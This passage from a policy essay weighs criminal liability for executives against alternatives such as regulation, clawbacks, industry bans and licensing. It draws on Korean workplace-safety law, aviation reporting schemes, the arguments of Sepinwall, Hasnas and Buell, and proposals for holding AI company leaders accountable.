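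A better test compares workplaces the law covered with those it did not, since most small firms were exempt until 2024. Deaths at all workplaces fell from 644 in 2022 to 598 in 2023, and the government did not credit the law for the drop, according to Daum's *Fewer workers die at industrial sites*. Deaths fell by about 5% at the larger workplaces, which the law covered, and by about 9% at the smaller ones, which it did not. Differences of this size over one year could easily be due to chance, but they are no evidence that the law reduced deaths.

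The Australian figures don't show whether the threat of prison improves safety either. The rate of workplace deaths fell by more than half between 2007 and 2018, before most states had an offence of industrial manslaughter, and was no lower in 2023 than in 2018. Safer vehicles and changes in the kinds of work people do could affect the rate as much as any criminal law.

### Hidden injuries and defensive paperwork

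Critics predict that executives who fear prison will hide problems instead of fixing them. South Korea had signs of concealment even before its new law. In 2014 its recorded rate of non-fatal injuries at work was 0.53%, against an average of 2.7% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Yet its rate of workplace deaths was the highest in the comparison, according to *Mining Hidden Knowledge About Illegal Compensation for Occupational Injury*. An employer can hide a broken arm much more easily than a death, so the most likely explanation is that many injuries went unreported. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* attributes the underreporting partly to a wish to avoid punishment and partly to the cost of insurance. The new law gives employers another reason to hide injuries.

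The law also produced a great deal of paperwork. The Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* describes building-site staff writing records to protect their chief executive from prosecution. Such records are useful if they lead someone to check the scaffolding. Even if they don't, they may convince a court that the company had a safety system, though the judges in the Aricell case were not persuaded by general rules that nobody had applied to lithium batteries.

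Executives can also pass the risk of prosecution down to a safety officer, as some Korean acquittals suggest. Shifting the risk this way is unfair if the officer has no real power.

Aviation provides the best evidence that fear of punishment discourages people from reporting mistakes. Since the 1970s, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report incidents confidentially to NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives fines and licence suspensions for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. After Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect aviation staff who reported incidents, its air traffic controllers reported far more of them.

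These schemes show that protecting staff brings in more information, but not that executives should be immune. A legislature could protect an engineer who reports a burning heater and still punish the executive who ignores the report. But an executive who fears the report may discourage the engineer from writing it.

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of civil suits can discourage AI companies from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. This problem may be worse in AI than in other industries because developers often know more than anyone else about what their systems can do. Ramakrishnan wants government or independent experts to check the companies' work before anyone is hurt. His argument concerns damages, but executives have even more reason to fear a document that could send them to prison. Requiring companies to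 run specified tests and report the results would reduce this problem, because they could not avoid the evidence without breaking the law.

### Sepinwall: sharing the company's guilt

Prison might be justified even if it deters few people, provided the executives deserve it. Many victims' families think they do. In October 2026, bereaved relatives protested outside South Korea's Supreme Court after it upheld a four-year sentence for Aricell's chief executive (Lim, 2026, *Bereaved families protest Supreme Court's decision*).

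Sepinwall thinks executives can deserve punishment for crimes they neither took part in nor carelessly allowed. Her argument, including later work that Hasnas quotes in *The Real Danger of the Responsibility Surplus*, has four steps.

1. A company can act only because its executives keep it running, so they contribute to its crimes as well as its successes.
2. Executives owe the company loyalty and commit themselves to its success.
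3. That commitment is why they deserve a bonus when the company does well, even if they did little to bring it about.
4. For the same reason, they deserve a share of the blame when the company commits a crime.

She compares a company to a relay team, which loses its medals if one runner took drugs, whether or not the others knew. In her later work, she accepts that an executive could be guilty of a crime he or she could not have prevented. This goes further than *Park*, which allows a defence of powerlessness.

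Hasnas, a professor of ethics and law at Georgetown University, doubts the last step, because feeling to blame for a team's failure is different from being to blame. He accepts that an executive's commitment may justify taking back gains from wrongdoing, but not moral condemnation. The relay example supports him, because the innocent runners return their medals but nobody punishes them for doping. He also points out that every employee helps keep a company running, so the first step does not single out executives.

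Sepinwall can reply that she would convict only executives who also get the credit when the company does well, and that the sentence should match their share of the blame. She also recommends only mild penalties. These limits make her proposal less harsh, but it would still convict people of a crime for someone else's conduct, and a legislature could adopt her theory without the mild penalties. Her argument supports taking back an executive's bonus much better than it supports prison.

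### Hasnas: driving out careful executives

Hasnas makes a practical argument that would apply even if Sepinwall were right about blame. No executive can stop every employee from breaking the law. If the law punishes executives regardless of how careful they were, principled people will avoid such jobs, and those who treat prosecution as a business risk will take them. Companies will then spend less on preventing crimes, and their executives will have more reason to hide the crimes that occur.

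Hasnas borrows his reasoning from civil law. In an American case, a railway tank car leaked a toxic chemical in Chicago, and the railway company whose yard was polluted sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. The court explained that liability for negligence encourages people to be careful, while liability without fault encourages them to do less of the activity or move it elsewhere. Hasnas concludes that society should use liability without fault only for activities it wants less of, and that running a company is not one of them.

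Hasnas's claim that care would not protect executives is the weak point in his argument. Even if the law accepts no excuses, an executive who keeps rats out of a warehouse is less likely to face charges over rats, so executives would still have a good reason to be careful. Hasnas could answer that some violations will always occur in a company with thousands of employees, and that a scrupulous person may refuse to run even a small risk of a criminal record. That is plausible, but he gives no evidence that it happens. Food and drug companies have operated under the responsible corporate officer doctrine since 1943 with no visible shortage of honest managers, but they are a poor test because prosecutors seldom use the doctrine.

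Hasnas would keep penalties for executives who acted negligently, recklessly or intentionally, so his argument is no defence for an executive who read a warning about a dangerous product and ignored it. It counts against convicting executives merely because of their position.

### Buell: regulating instead of punishing

Buell agrees that senior managers can bear serious moral responsibility for a disaster. But he thinks criminal law is a poor tool for governing large companies, which exist to divide work and take risks. He also doubts that courts can define a crime of delegating badly.

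He applies this to Britain's offence of making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail. Running a bank always involves some risk of insolvency, he argues, so knowing about that risk does not distinguish a guilty manager from an innocent one. Jurors would have to listen to rival experts explain how banks work, then decide whether the manager's conduct fell far enough below the proper standard. He doubts that any British court will ever imprison a manager under this law.

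Buell would rather change how companies work before anything goes wrong. He suggests regular inspections, because a predictable visit may hold a manager's attention better than a remote chance of arrest. He would also consider redesigning executive pay and stopping companies from growing too large for a few people to control.

Regulators fail too. A company can hide a defect from an inspector, as GM did, and an agency may lack the staff or expertise to notice it. Inspectors also need some sanction against managers who lie to them or ignore their orders. Buell partly addresses these problems by proposing that regulators make senior managers document the facts they reviewed and the decisions they approved. With those records, prosecutors could prove the involvement of some managers who would otherwise have stayed detached, and could use ordinary criminal law against those who had approved a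 known danger. The deterrence studies also support regulation combined with other measures more strongly than punishment alone.

### Billions to gain and nothing to lose

A newer argument is that AI leaders can make billions from decisions that endanger the public while "risking nothing personally", as Giorgos Tsetis complains in *Giorgos Tsetis: no one is personally accountable for AI* (2026). Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements. He says the prospect of legal responsibility for harm kept him awake at night, and that it made him look for dangers that were not on any safety checklist and ensure that bad news reached him early. His experience contradicts the prediction that personal liability drives out careful people, though one successful founder's account of himself is weak evidence.

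Tsetis invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI, which gives him a reason to want public trust in the industry. He argues that personal accountability would help build that trust. He wants consequences for leaders who knowingly release seriously risky systems, underfund safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings or hide problems from regulators and the public, but he does not say whether the consequences should be civil or criminal.

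These leaders already face some risk, because existing laws on fraud and manslaughter apply to them and a disaster could wipe out the value of their shares. But a founder can keep all the gains from a successful gamble, while the losses from a catastrophe could far exceed everything the founder and the company own. That imbalance justifies making leaders bear more of the risk, though it does not settle how guilty they must be before a court can imprison them.

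The four kinds of conduct Tsetis lists also need different treatment. Criminal law can already deal with some leaders who hide dangers or ignore specific warnings. Underfunding a safety team raises the problem Buell describes. It is much harder to define as a crime because a jury would have to decide how much money was enough.

### Taking back pay, bans and licences

Three other measures could make executives personally responsible without sending them to prison. The first is to take back their pay, known as a clawback. Publicly listed American companies must recover executives' bonuses that were based on incorrect financial results, even if the executives were not at fault. The rule does not apply when a product kills people but the accounts are correct. A legislature could extend the rule by requiring companies to hold back part of an executive's pay for several years and cancel it after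 a serious, preventable safety failure.

A clawback fits Sepinwall's argument, because the executive returns a reward for success that the company did not fairly earn. Hasnas accepts that the same reasoning may justify clawbacks. They would be a weaker threat to AI founders, whose wealth comes mainly from shares rather than annual bonuses. Making founders wait longer to sell those shares might have more effect.

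A ban on serving as an executive prevents a person from taking similar risks at another company. In 2020 an American banking regulator banned John Stumpf, the former head of Wells Fargo, from the industry for life, and he agreed to pay $17.5 million. He had resigned over accounts the bank opened without customers' permission, and Buell doubts that prosecutors could have proved he directed the fraud. Regulators can therefore ban an executive whose conduct would not support a conviction. A ban can also end a career, so the executive should have a fair hearing and a chance to appeal. A banned founder who keeps a majority of the voting shares may still control the company, unless the ban also forbids that control.

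Licensing would take effect before anyone was hurt. In Britain, regulators must already approve appointments to the most senior jobs in banking. A similar rule could require executives who approve powerful AI systems to show that they understand the safety tests and have the authority to stop a release. The regulator could withdraw the licence of an executive who ignored a warning, without having to prove that acting on it would have saved a particular person.

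Licensing depends on a regulator that can judge competence in a field where systems change every few months. It could also protect established companies if only their executives could afford to qualify, and it gives officials considerable power over who may run a business. The regulator would still need criminal penalties for executives who invented test results or released a system after losing their licence.
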